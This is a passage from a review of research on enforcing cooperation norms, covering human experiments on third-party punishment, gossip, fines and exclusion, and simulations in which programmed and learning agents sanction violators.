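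For each possible gift below an even split, roughly 60% of the 22 onlookers chose to punish the divider. A divider who kept everything lost 42 points on average and ended with 58, compared with 50 for sharing equally. In general, onlookers deducted about 8.4 points for each additional 10 a divider kept, so keeping more still left the divider slightly better off. Recipients expected them to deduct 9.9 points.

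The threat of punishment doesn't seem to have made dividers generous. They gave 24.5 points on average, while players in dictator games without punishment typically give about 20% of the sum. The comparison is loose because the second figure comes from other experiments. It is well established that onlookers punish, but this game gives little sign that the punishment deters selfish divisions.

The second experiment used the 10-point prisoner's dilemma described earlier. When one player sent their points and the other kept theirs, 11 of 24 onlookers punished the one who kept. The average deduction was about 10 points, almost exactly what a player gains by keeping. When both players kept their points, only 5 of the 24 punished, and the average deduction fell below 2 points. Most onlookers apparently held a conditional norm, under which exploiting a cooperator is much worse than defecting against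 another defector.

In a further experiment, Fehr and Fischbacher compared punishment by onlookers with punishment by victims. Victims took an average of 25.2 points from a defector, which made defection clearly unprofitable. Onlookers took an average of 9.3 points from a defector who had exploited a cooperator, and 1.8 points from players who had cooperated. After one onlooker's punishment, a player with a cooperative partner ended with 30.7 points for defecting and 28.3 for cooperating. If two onlookers had each punished at these rates, the defector would have ended with 21.5 points and the cooperator with 26.5.

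Fehr and Fischbacher point out that real violations often have more than one witness. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, also note that third-party punishment could be weak in these experiments because there is only one onlooker. But a second witness helps only if both punish, and each has a reason to leave punishment to the other (the second-order free-rider problem).

Punishment by a third party may teach a norm better than punishment by the victim, since a victim may simply be angry and a third party has no private grievance. Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020), in *The source of punishment matters*, tested this in two experiments on people who watched someone being punished for an unfair division. Observers were more likely to conclude that unfair division was unusual and unacceptable when a third party had punished it than when the victim had. Third-party punishment also reduced their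 own selfishness more when they later had money to share.

### What punishing earns the punisher

Fehr and Fischbacher's questionnaire results are consistent with the idea that anger drives people to pay for third-party punishment, but they don't prove it. Anger could still benefit the punisher in the long run if other people prefer to deal with someone who gets angry at cheats. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues developed this idea into a model and tested it in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016).

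The model has two types of agent. Trustworthy agents gain by cooperating when others trust them, and exploitative agents gain by cheating. Agents cannot see one another's type. Punishing a cheat is a useful signal of trustworthiness if trustworthy agents tend to lose less by it, and Jordan and colleagues give two reasons why they might. The person whom the punisher protects may return the favour, which is worth more to an agent that benefits from cooperation anyway. A trustworthy agent also attracts more partners, who can protect it from retaliation.

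In the online experiment, some players saw a person refuse to share money and decided whether to pay to punish that person. They then played a *trust game* with a new partner. The partner chose how much money to send, the experimenter tripled it, and the player chose how much to send back. Partners could base the amount they sent on whether the player had punished, and players knew this.

Among 397 pairs in which punishing was the only available signal, partners sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers. Punishers also returned 8 percentage points more, so this trust was justified. Jordan and colleagues also checked whether partners were just afraid of punishers. In a game where it pays to be generous to someone who might retaliate, punishers received only 3 percentage points more, so fear is unlikely to explain much of the effect.

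The advantage shrank when players had a better way to show their character. In another 393 pairs, players could also share money themselves. Partners then sent punishers just 4 percentage points more than non-punishers, after allowing for whether the punishers had shared. Punishers were also no more trustworthy than anyone else. The proportion of players who punished fell from 41% to 30%. Sharing raised trust by 37 percentage points in this condition and by 39 when players couldn't punish.

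The fall in punishment is the main evidence that some people punish to look good. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison group whose decisions nobody would see. Still, the result suggests that a market can get some enforcement without paying for it by showing who enforces. Under Kim and Murase's rule, a donor similarly punishes a known cheat to protect its own record. Agents may do less of this unpaid enforcement once they can build a good reputation in other ways, such as through a long history of honest sales.

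### Outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that economists had read too much into such results. He accepted that experiments reveal a disposition to punish, but thought they had not shown that costly punishment by individuals sustains cooperation in real communities. Experimenters make punishment cheap, anonymous and safe when they give people a button marked "deduct points". Anthropologists who study small societies mostly report gossip, ridicule and ostracism, which involve little sacrifice, or penalties that the group agrees on together.

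In one of the replies published with Guala's article, Simon Gächter, who had run many of the laboratory experiments, argued that punishment may be hard to observe in the field because people rarely need to use it once cooperation is established. A year earlier, though, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd had published a field case from the Turkana, East African herders whose cattle raids can involve several hundred warriors. Turkana communities beat or fine men who desert or show cowardice. This punishment is material and helps sustain large-scale cooperation, but the community imposes it collectively, so the case does little to show that lone onlookers can sustain cooperation in the same way.

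Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014), in *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field*, tested third-party enforcement more directly by staging violations in front of strangers on railway platforms in Cologne. An actor threw a paper or plastic cup on the ground near a waiting passenger. The passenger could tell the actor off, which risked an argument. In some versions the actor then dropped some books, so the passenger could also punish by not helping to pick them up.

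*How do we punish norm violators?* (2014), a press account of the study, reports that 18.6% of passengers helped an actor who had littered, compared with 42.9% when the actor had not littered. Some passengers confronted the actor, but fewer did so when they could withhold help instead. Strangers did not reward those who confronted the actor. In NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment*, Nikiforakis, one of the three researchers, attributes the preference for withholding help to the risk of retaliation.

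The follow-up, *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016), casts more doubt on the laboratory evidence. The experimenters returned to Cologne and had an actor drop either an empty coffee cup or a large paper bag of rubbish that included the cup. Passengers in a separate survey were more bothered by the bag and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand, but people did not confront the actor more often for dropping it. If punishment had responded to severity as it does in the laboratory, the rate of confrontation would have risen from about 26% to 58%.

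Over 404 encounters, passengers confronted the actor about the bag no more often than about the cup (14.4% versus 14.9%), and they spoke no more harshly. They helped in 13% of encounters after the cup and 12% after the bag. Each actor had chosen a passenger standing alone, so these passengers weren't leaving the job to another witness.

The surveys suggest why. Among people who said they would be bothered but would not confront the litterer, 54% gave fear of retaliation as a reason when the litter was a cup, and 67% when it was a bag of rubbish. Someone who leaves a bag of rubbish on a platform may seem more likely to retaliate. The explanation for withheld help is different. Nearly everyone who would refuse to help one litterer would refuse to help both, because dropping the cup was already reason enough.

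This matters for deterrence because larger violations usually bring larger gains. A fixed penalty may deter small violations but leave large ones profitable. However, littering is a minor offence and all the actors in the follow-up were women, so people may show more or less courage in other situations. Because the litterers were actors, the study also doesn't show whether the passengers' reactions would have changed a real litterer's behaviour.

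People who know each other can also punish without confrontation. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* surveyed people each day for two weeks about violations they had come across, counting physical or verbal confrontation as direct punishment and gossip or exclusion as indirect. People's choices depended on what they stood to gain from changing the offender's behaviour, on the risk of retaliation and on their emotions. Guala therefore seems right that laboratory experiments exaggerate how often individuals pay to punish strangers. But people do punish outside the laboratory, though often through gossip or exclusion, which are easier and safer than confrontation.

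### Disapproval, fines and expulsion

If people outside the laboratory mostly rely on sanctions that demand little of the punisher, it matters how well those sanctions work. Public goods experiments can compare them directly with fines and measure whether the group ends up richer. More cooperation does not guarantee a richer group, because the group loses both what punishers spend and what their targets forfeit.

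In 2003, David Masclet and three colleagues published the simplest comparison of material penalties with expressions of disapproval. Groups of four played a public goods game in which every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member. After ten rounds without sanctions, players could assign points to one another. In one version, each point reduced the target's earnings for the round by a tenth and cost the sender a fee. In the other, points expressed disapproval and did not affect anyone's earnings.

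Both kinds of point raised contributions by similar amounts at first, but disapproval became somewhat less effective over time, and fines kept contributions higher. Each additional token contributed gave the group a net gain of 0.6 tokens. The group kept all of that gain under the disapproval rule, but under the fines it also had to pay for enforcement. Disapproval therefore left the group better off in the early rounds, when contributions were similar. The longer the game lasts, the more the extra contributions under fines help offset the cost of enforcement.

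Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman tested exclusion in 2005. Members of a sixteen-person group could see how much each of the others had contributed and vote to expel anyone. A majority vote sent the person to a separate group, where members had a smaller endowment. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of endowments, and earnings were significantly higher than in groups that could not expel anyone. A group that expels someone loses what that person might have contributed, so it loses little if the threat of expulsion is credible and rarely has to be carried out.

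In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to live under sanctions. At the start of each of 30 rounds, 84 players chose between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could pay to reward or fine each other. Each unit spent on a fine took three units from the target. Only 37% chose the sanctioning group in the first round, and its members initially earned less, partly because they were paying to punish one another.

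After several rounds the ranking reversed. Contributions in the group without sanctions fell towards zero, while members of the sanctioning group gave nearly everything they had and rarely needed to punish. By the last round 93% of players had joined the sanctioning group. Many who had contributed little raised their contributions as soon as they moved, before anyone had fined them, which looks like deterrence. But they had chosen to move, perhaps because they had already decided to cooperate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of choosing the group.

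The initial loss helps explain why short experiments often make fines look wasteful. In 2008, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Fines reduced net earnings in the short game and raised them in the long one. A platform that plans to operate for years should give more weight to the result from the long game, provided most of its agents stay long enough to learn.

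### Gossip with and without exclusion

Disapproval points reach only the person who misbehaved, while gossip reaches that person's future partners, who may be able to act on it. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) measured how much of gossip's effect depends on what those partners can do.

The experiment had 216 participants, who played in nine sessions of 24. Players met in groups of four, with new partners every round, and each had 10 points to keep or contribute. The experimenter doubled the contributions and divided them equally. Everyone played three versions of the game for six rounds each, in varying order. The first version had no sanctions. In the second, a player could send a note about one current partner to that person's next group. In the third, the next group could also vote, after reading the notes, to exclude one person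 for a round, which took at least two votes.

| Version of the game | Average contribution in round 1 (of 10) | Total contribution over six rounds (of 60) | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanctions | 4.9 | 17.5 | Falling |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 29.8 | Falling |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 | Rising |

The first-round figures are the best evidence of deterrence in any of these experiments. Nobody had yet sent a note or voted in that version, so the higher contributions must come from knowing the rules. The threat of gossip alone added 1.1 points, and the possibility of exclusion added another 0.8. Some players had already played another version, but Feinberg and colleagues found that the order of the versions did not affect the results.

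In the later rounds, players could gossip about free-riders but could not exclude them. They gossiped on 85% of the occasions when they could, mostly about people who had contributed less than the rest. Members of a group that received a warning about a free-rider could respond only by contributing less themselves, which hurt the other two members as much as the free-rider. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that warnings may even have reduced cooperation by making people afraid of being exploited.

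When groups could exclude people, they used the notes to decide whom to exclude, and were more likely to choose those the previous group had described badly. After sitting out a round, the excluded people contributed 2.9 points more than before, while everyone else contributed 0.3 more. Some of this difference may only reflect how little the excluded people had been contributing, because people who already give 8 or 9 points out of 10 have little room to give more. But the increase brought them close to the level of the rest of the group.

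Over the first three rounds, groups that could exclude members cooperated more but earned less. Players missed 15% of their rounds because they were excluded, and when someone was excluded, the multiplier for the remaining three people fell from 2 to 1.5. Each point contributed then still returned half a point to its contributor, but only 1.5 points to the group instead of 2. Individual earnings in the exclusion version were the highest of the three versions by round 5, and group earnings were the highest by round 6.

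Two years later, Junhui Wu, Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange compared gossip directly with fines, using 265 Americans recruited online. The game was similar but lasted four rounds, and players could not exclude anyone. Some players could send free notes to a person's next partners, some could pay 1 point to take 3 from another player, and others could do both or neither.

Average contributions were 7.4 points with gossip and 6.4 without it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. They were 7.2 with fines and 6.6 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of fines seemed to grow in the last two rounds, so four rounds may have been too few to judge it.

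The difference in earnings was much clearer. Over the four rounds, players earned 64 points when they could gossip and 56 when they could not, but they earned only 55 when they could fine one another and 65 when they could not. The extra contributions under fines were worth only about 2.5 points per player, because each point contributed produced a net gain of one point. Players lost several times that much through fining, counting both the points they spent on fines and the points fines took from them. Adding gossip to fines recovered most of the loss, and players who could do both fined less.

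The effect of gossip also carried over to a later trust game with new partners, where nobody could gossip or punish. Players who had been able to gossip earlier sent 7.9 of their 10 points, compared with 6.4 among those who had not, and returned 40% of what they received instead of 32%. The option to fine had no such effect. Two rounds are too few to show how long the effect lasts. Experimenters sometimes filled in for participants who dropped out, following a fixed strategy, but the results were the same when they included the stand-ins' data.

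Gossip may not always be better value than fines. The experimenters charged for every deduction but not for notes. Outside the laboratory, people who warn others may face retaliation or spend time collecting proof. The game was also very short, which favours gossip given what the longer experiments found about fines. An earlier meta-analysis by Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Van Lange found that fines raise cooperation across many experiments, so the weak effect here is probably not typical.

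Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski found in 2006 that reputation and fines can work well together. Their players alternated a public goods game with decisions about whether to help someone whose past behaviour they could see. When players could also impose fines, they did so much less often than in a game with fines alone, but the fines were heavier and reserved for free-riders. This combination made cooperation more efficient, and players who had a choice came to prefer it.

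The most successful arrangements use reputation for ordinary cases and keep a stronger sanction in reserve. That sanction was exclusion in Feinberg and colleagues' game and a fine in Rockenbach and Milinski's. None of these experiments compares exclusion with fines of equal size, with the same information and the same running cost, so they don't show which of the two a designer should choose.

### Punishing the people who cooperate

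All this assumes that people punish those who break the norm, but Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter showed in 2008 that this assumption can fail badly. They ran the same public goods game, with and without fines, in sixteen cities with 1,120 participants in total. As before, each token spent on a fine took three tokens from the target.

In every city, people fined free-riders. In some, they also fined members who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and his colleagues call *antisocial punishment*. This was rare in Boston and Copenhagen and common in Athens, Riyadh and Muscat. When fines were allowed, contributions averaged 18.0 of 20 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens. Where cooperators had a good chance of losing money, people had less reason to cooperate, and the group paid for enforcement but gained little from it.

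Some antisocial punishment was probably revenge. A free-rider who has just lost points may suspect the highest contributors, who are the most likely to have punished them. Antisocial punishment was more common where norms of civic cooperation were weak and people had less confidence in the rule of law. These correlations across sixteen groups, mostly of students, don't establish a cause.

Like mistaken punishment, antisocial punishment weakens deterrence by narrowing the gap between what free-riders and contributors expect to lose. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, onlookers took some points from cooperators as well as defectors, which helped make defection profitable.

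In Feinberg and colleagues' experiment, groups never excluded their highest contributor. One possible reason is that exclusion needed two votes out of three, so no player could take revenge alone, whereas in Herrmann's game a single player could impose a fine. It may matter just as much that the participants were American, since antisocial punishment was also rare among Herrmann's participants in Boston. A vote would offer less protection against agents that plan together.

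### Agents that feel no shame

People dislike punishment for reasons besides the material loss. *Enforcement of Fairness Norms by Punishment* distinguishes two explanations of why punishment works. In one, people want to obey the norm as long as others do, and punishment hurts mainly because it makes them feel guilty and shows them how strongly others disapprove. In the other, people are self-interested and respond to the material loss. Most experiments with people combine the two effects, so the effect of punishment on an agent that responds only to payoffs has to be worked out separately.

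Masclet's disapproval points took no tokens from the people who received them, so a program that cared only about tokens would have ignored them unless it expected to lose tokens later. People's higher contributions must have come from their feelings, from what they learned about the norm from the points, or from a hope of encouraging others. A program could also learn the norm from disapproval without feeling ashamed, but if it already knew the norm and didn't care about it, it would have no reason to change its behavior.

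The effect of gossip without exclusion is harder to judge. In Feinberg and colleagues' game, each contributed point returned only half a point to its contributor, so a player who contributed nothing instead of all 10 points gained 5 points in that round. If the three other members of the next group heard about it and contributed less, the free-rider lost half a point for every point they withheld. They would have to withhold 10 points among them to cancel the gain. They might well do that if they were annoyed, but gossip would give a purely self-interested player a reason to contribute only if that player expected this response.

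The threat of exclusion could influence such a player much more easily. An excluded player earned nothing for a round, while playing was worth at least 10 points, even if nobody in the group contributed. Since free-riding gained only 5 points, a one-in-two chance of exclusion would be enough to deter it. If the others contributed everything, a player who also contributed earned 20 points, so a one-in-four chance would be enough. Exclusion probably also hurt people's feelings, but the lost points were enough to deter a player who cared only about earnings.

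That deterrent should disappear in the final round, when no further group can exclude anyone. An agent that cared only about points and knew the game was ending would then contribute nothing. But even people who had contributed less than half their points in the first round gave an average of 7.8 in the sixth. They may have come to see contributing as right, or simply formed a habit. In a market with the same rules, payoff-maximising programs could look equally cooperative until shortly before the closing date, then stop contributing.

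Onlookers in these experiments seem to punish because they are angry or because it will make them look good. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* describes comparisons with other primates as confirming that the behaviour is unique to humans. A trading program won't necessarily spend its budget on a stranger's behalf, so a designer may have to instruct or pay it to do so. The program might also enforce norms more boldly than a person, because it need not fear a confrontation.

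Language models complicate this because they learn from text in which people blame, forgive and feel ashamed. A model could reproduce the human pattern without the feelings behind it, or could describe shame fluently and still take the profitable option. Several teams have now repeated these games with language models. Researchers can use the human results to help choose which sanctions to test on such agents, but not to predict how the agents will respond.

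## Simulations with programmed and learning agents

In an experiment with people, researchers choose only the rules, but in a simulation they also program the players' behaviour. They can leave out shame or represent it as a number, and they can run the same market hundreds of times with one rule changed. However, the results may follow rather directly from what they programmed. A successful simulation shows that a form of enforcement can work for agents that behave as programmed. In most of these simulations, agents either never change their behaviour or change it in response to payoffs.

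### Blocking violators in a network

Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, in *Friends No More*, looked for a way to exclude norm violators from a system that nobody runs. Their example was Gnutella, a file-sharing network in which each computer knows only a few others and finds the rest by asking them. Users could download files without sharing any, and there was no central server to stop them.

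In their model, an agent looking for a partner asks a neighbour to name its own neighbours, then asks one of those, and so on until it chooses a partner. The agents between the two partners are called *mediators*. The partners then play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Some of the honest agents are *enforcers*. When a partner cheats an enforcer, the enforcer blocks the cheat and tells the mediators, and any mediator that is also an enforcer blocks it too. A blocking agent refuses to play with the cheat or give it other agents' names. If all its neighbours block it, the cheat has no way into the network. Warning only the mediators keeps the number of messages down and still reaches agents that the cheat has relied on to find victims.

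Each simulation had 100 agents and lasted 1,000 rounds. Up to half of the agents were violators, which always defected. The researchers varied the shape of the network and the shares of violators and enforcers, and ran every combination 50 times.

Violations generally fell as the share of enforcers rose. They fell furthest in a tree, where each agent except the one at the top has a single parent. Violators did better in random networks and in "small-world" networks, which have a regular pattern of links plus a few random shortcuts. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues did not settle why enforcement works better in trees. A likely reason is that a tree has only one path between any two agents, so one enforcer can cut a violator off from a whole branch, whereas in the other networks the violator can often reach the same agents by another path.

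In the random and small-world networks, average violations rose again when every honest agent was an enforcer. The researchers think that violators, with nobody left to exploit, found paths to one another. When two violators meet, both defect, and the simulation counts two violations.

Enforcers can also protect honest agents that never block anyone. When such an agent asks an enforcer for names, the enforcer can leave out the agents it has blocked. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues report that this reduced violations against these agents in random and small-world networks, and made little difference in trees. (Their printed formula for the improvement would give a negative number when violations fall, so the ratio in it is presumably upside down.)

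Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2009) later proved, in *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement*, that under certain conditions the number of violations cannot exceed the number of links in the network. A violator can reach victims only through its neighbours, so if victims always report and everyone on the path then blocks the violator, each violation closes at least one of the violator's links. Under these conditions, the limit is 99 violations in a tree of 100 agents and 500 in a network of 100 agents with ten neighbours each. In this version, both partners also sign a record of what they did, so that the agents on the path can check an accusation.

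In theory, the threat of blocking is strong. If everyone enforces, a violator with four neighbours can cheat about four times, gaining 2 more each time than by playing honestly, and is then shut out of every later game, each worth 3. The simulations in *Friends No More* can't show deterrence, though, because violators there keep defecting however many agents block them. Violations fall because blocked violators have fewer chances to defect. Enforcers also lose no points by blocking or warning, and Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues planned to add such a loss in later work.

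### When the group needs the agents it excludes

Excluding free riders is harder for a group that needs everyone's work than for a file-sharing network, which loses nothing by shutting out a user who never shares. In *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues simulated 90 agents trying to escape a 60-level pit with an enemy guarding each level. In each round of a battle, an agent can fight, defend or hide. Hiding is safest for the agent, but if too many hide, the enemy survives and keeps hurting the group.

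After each victory the survivors share out swords, shields and potions. They also agree on a rule that sets who must fight or defend, based on each agent's health, stamina and equipment. An elected chair can punish rule-breakers only by banning them from taking equipment for a number of levels.

Such a ban may do little to punish a free-rider, because an agent that hides has already withdrawn from the group's work and exclusion just keeps it out. Without new equipment, the agent also falls behind the enemies, which grow stronger at each level, so it may have to hide again and incur another ban. The ban also leaves the group with one fewer fighter.

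Blackledge and colleagues compared three ways to set the length of the ban, and measured the average level the group reached over 30 runs. With a fixed length, groups did best when the ban lasted four levels. With no ban, unreliable agents took swords and then didn't use them. Bans of seven levels or more did about as badly as no ban, because too few agents had the equipment to fight. Long bans are wasteful here even when every banned agent is guilty, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' model of online communities, long punishments were wasteful because some reports were wrong.

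Under the second method, called dynamic, the chair could lengthen a ban by one level if the offender was in unusually good health, or shorten it by one level if the offender was in unusually poor health. This improved results when the starting length was too short, but long bans still did harm.

The third method was graduated exclusion, based on a principle that the political economist Elinor Ostrom proposed for communities managing shared resources. Each repeated offence lengthens the ban by one level, up to a maximum. Groups got further as the maximum rose to five, after which their results levelled off instead of falling. An agent must serve bans totalling ten levels before it faces a five-level ban. Blackledge and colleagues suggest that no agent got that far, so a higher maximum would have changed nothing.

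The paper concludes that graduated exclusion is the best of the three, but its results support a narrower claim. All three did equally well at the best length, about four levels, but with graduated exclusion a designer can set the maximum far too high without doing harm. This matters a good deal to a group that has only one chance to choose the length.

Forgiveness also reduced the damage from long bans under fixed-length exclusion. In some runs, each new chair cancelled the bans that the previous one had imposed, so a seven-level ban might end after three levels.

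Blackledge and colleagues attribute most of these differences to which agents end up with the equipment. A moderate ban keeps swords from agents that would waste them and still leaves enough agents armed. They suggest that graduated bans may also give offenders time to change their strategy, but they report only how far the group got, which doesn't show whether any hider started fighting.

### How large a penalty should be, and what should come with it

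Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) explain in *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment* that a fixed penalty is hard to choose because it may be too weak to discourage violations or strong enough to harm the whole system. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011) found in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* that the size of penalty needed depends on whether the punisher also states the norm.

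Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma with neighbours in a network, for the same payoffs as in the ostracism model. An agent that cooperated can then pay to punish a partner that defected. In plain punishment, the defector just loses points. In the other form, the punisher also tells the defector that it broke a norm and should keep it in future. (Villatoro and colleagues call only the second form a sanction. In the terms used here, both are.)

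Whether an agent cooperates depends on its recent payoffs and on how *salient* the norm is to it, meaning how important the norm seems to be in the group. Salience rises when the agent sees others follow the norm, state it or punish violations, and falls when defectors go unpunished. An agent doesn't recognise the norm until it has heard two statements of it and seen ten actions that follow or defend it, so the researchers started each simulation with some agents that already held the norm.

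Punishment produced cooperation with or without a message when the penalty was 5 points, but only with a message when it was 3. For penalties of a fixed size, adding the message also reduced the social cost of reaching cooperation by an average of 32%.

The deterrence condition helps explain why the smaller fine failed on its own. Defecting against a cooperator gains an agent 2 points, so a 3-point fine deters defection only if at least two in three defections are fined, compared with two in five for a 5-point fine. The agents in this simulation became less willing to use plain punishment when defection increased, so the smaller fine was likely to fail when the group needed it.

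The advantage of the message is partly built into the model. In the formula for salience, a punishment with a message counts three times as much as one without. Agents also become more willing to punish with a message as the norm becomes more salient, whether or not defection is falling. The simulation was therefore very unlikely to show that messages are useless. Villatoro and colleagues tuned the weights with data from experiments they ran with economists, which makes the weights less arbitrary. They also made agents ignore the cost of punishing when deciding whether to punish, which removes the second-order free-rider problem.

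Better evidence comes from experiments with people, because researchers can't program how people respond to a message. In laboratory experiments reported in *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) found that fines combined with a stated norm produced higher and more stable cooperation than either did alone, at a lower cost to the group. As with Masclet's disapproval points, the finding may not apply to programs that respond only to payoffs.

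Villatoro and colleagues also let agents adjust the size of the penalty as conditions changed. In principle, the penalty can be large while many agents defect and shrink once few do, so the group doesn't punish more heavily than it needs to. They conclude from the simulations as a whole that punishment with a message is more effective, uses fewer resources, and makes cooperation more resilient to sudden changes. Salience adds to this resilience because an agent to which the norm is highly salient keeps cooperating for a while after enforcement weakens. Their adjustment rule applies to the population as a whole, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues fit the penalty to the individual offender in a variant of Axelrod's metanorm model.

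### Writing a sanction as a program

A rule such as "add one level for each repeated offence" must be written in a form that agents can read. In the programming language of Yan and colleagues, a sanction is a separate rule with a name, a condition, a target and content. A norm lists the sanction rules that apply when an agent meets its obligation and those that apply when it does not. In the earlier example of alice's missed deadline, the sanction rule creates a fine only if alice is not dealing with an emergency.

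The language only records that alice owes a fine, so the system's designer must also specify a sanctioner to read that record and collect the fine. The sanctioner could be another agent, such as bob, or part of the environment, like a camera system that automatically fines drivers who run a red light.

Yan and colleagues applied this to a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt and other liquids. A plant agent assigns orders to filling stations, and each station directs a valve. Sanctions may apply if a bottle contains too much or too little liquid.

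| Condition | Sanctioner | Target | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve's record is below a threshold | Filling station | Valve | Adjust its estimate of the flow rate |
| Three violations in a row | Filling station | Valve | Start the self-cleaning procedure |
| The station's record is below a threshold | Plant | Filling station | Change the station's record |
| Five violations in a row | Plant | Filling station | Give the station no further orders |
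| Five violations in a row | Plant | Filling station | Ask a person to repair the station |

The list includes reputational loss, exclusion and a form of graduated response, but hardly any of it relies on deterrence. Overfilling a bottle brings a blocked valve no benefit, and the threat of a bad record cannot prevent it. The first two sanctions correct the fault, and the fourth limits the damage while someone repairs the station. This may be the right approach to many violations by programs, where the cause is a defect rather than a calculation of gain and loss.

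The design behind the language also separates five tasks that other simulations tend to merge: detecting a violation, choosing a sanction, applying it, checking whether it worked and revising the rules. Yan and colleagues implemented the first three and left the last two for later, along with a test of whether the sanctions improve filling in the real plant.

### Learning to enforce

All the agents described so far follow rules that a programmer wrote. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent begins with more or less random behaviour and becomes more likely to repeat whatever has brought it reward. The programmer chooses the rewards, and the agent learns from experience whether cheating, cooperating or punishing brings reward.

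*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* is the first version of a study that Raphael Köster and colleagues published in 2022. Their agents moved around a simulated landscape eating berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came so much later that agents had difficulty connecting it with the berry. In some versions of the game, the poisonous berry was taboo, and eating one left a visible mark on the agent. Other agents could punish a marked agent, and the researchers rewarded them for doing so.

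Agents learned to avoid the poison better when eating it was taboo. The punishment came soon after the meal, so it was much easier to learn from than the illness. For such learners, a sanction can both outweigh the gain from a violation and replace a distant consequence with one the agent can notice.

Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Obeying this rule gains an agent nothing except freedom from punishment, but groups with both taboos learned to punish and comply sooner and more reliably than groups with only the useful taboo. They also collected more reward, especially in the middle stages of training. The researchers attribute this to practice, because with more ways to break a rule, agents saw more marked offenders and had more chances to learn how to punish them. Once other agents punished reliably, complying brought more reward than breaking the rules,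 and agents learned to comply.

Pointless rules helped in Köster's game because they gave agents practice at enforcement, which the agents had to learn from scratch. A market designer who can program the enforcers, or train them on staged violations, doesn't need such rules. The result also depends on the reward for punishing. Agents in the game profit by enforcing the norm, so none has a reason to leave enforcement to others.

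The researchers in that study decided what was taboo, but in a 2023 study by Eugene Vinitsky and several colleagues, the agents learn this from one another. Each agent can see every punishment in the group, although it learns separately and never sees the others' rewards. Part of its program uses those punishments to predict whether the group would approve of a given action. The agent also receives a small internal reward for punishing what the group punishes, and loses some reward for punishing what the group accepts.

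One test environment was a field of berries in several colours. Berries of a given colour ripen faster when more of the field has that colour, so the group does best if it settles on one. But the agents like different colours, and replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating. The researchers measured whether the field became mostly one colour and how much reward the group collected.

Ordinary learning agents had trouble coordinating, while the norm-learning agents tended to converge on a colour and collected more. When agents were slightly more likely early on to punish one kind of planting, others learned to predict disapproval of it and began punishing it too, which strengthened the tendency. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

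An agent that copies the group's punishments would help to enforce a harmful norm as readily as a useful one if the harmful norm started first. A public record of punishments would also be open to manipulation, since an agent that punished often early on could influence what the others come to treat as a violation. This second point is an inference, because these agents had no plan to manipulate one another.

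### Reputation in the reward

Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, studied how widely news of a violation must spread before learning agents cooperate. Each agent forms opinions of the others it observes, on a scale from −1 to 1, and may then average them with the opinions of nearby agents or of the whole population. The agents learn only how to behave; the rules for judging conduct are fixed, and all agents report their opinions truthfully.

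In the first game, 15 agents split into random groups of five each round and play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns an agent 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the others do. An agent gains approval by cooperating and loses it by defecting against someone who cooperated. The agents learned to defect without reputation, but cooperated in about 95% of rounds with it. How far gossip spread made little difference.

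Wu suggests that gossip added little because agents met so many others directly. The reward design may matter at least as much, because each agent receives its current reputation as extra reward in every round, on top of its points from the game. An agent that always exploits cooperators gets 3 points from the game but its reputation falls towards −1, for a total of about 2. One that always cooperates with them gets 2 points and a reputation near 1, for a total of about 3. Cooperation therefore brings more reward even if no other agent acts on the reputation.

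The program deducts reward automatically, so in this report's terms the deduction is closer to a material penalty than to reputational loss. These results show that agents learn to cooperate when a bad reputation directly reduces their reward, but not that other agents would penalize a bad reputation themselves.

In the second game, Harvest, ten agents collect apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby and stop growing where the agents have taken them all. Any agent can fire a beam that removes another from play for a while. In earlier work by other researchers, agents first stripped the field and later learned to remove their competitors, which let the apples recover. This exclusion did not depend on a norm, because agents fired the beam to get more apples for themselves.

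Wu's agents form a bad opinion of anyone they see take one of the last two apples in view, and a good opinion of anyone who could take one but leaves it. They also disapprove of firing the beam at an agent in good standing. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation brings neither approval nor disapproval, so the reputation system permits enforcement but does not reward it.

Agents without reputation collected up to 67 apples each early in training but only about 50 later, as they learned to strip the field faster. Agents with reputation collected more than 110 and removed one another less often. Wider gossip increased the harvest further and raised the share of beam shots that hit agents with bad reputations.

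But when opinions reached everyone, the harvest was less equal. According to Wu, an agent with a bad reputation became a target for the whole population, and repeated removals left it little chance to recover. Gossip among neighbours kept most of the benefit without this loss of equality. This fits the case against long exclusion in the survival game, although here nobody set the length of the exclusion, which resulted from many separate decisions.

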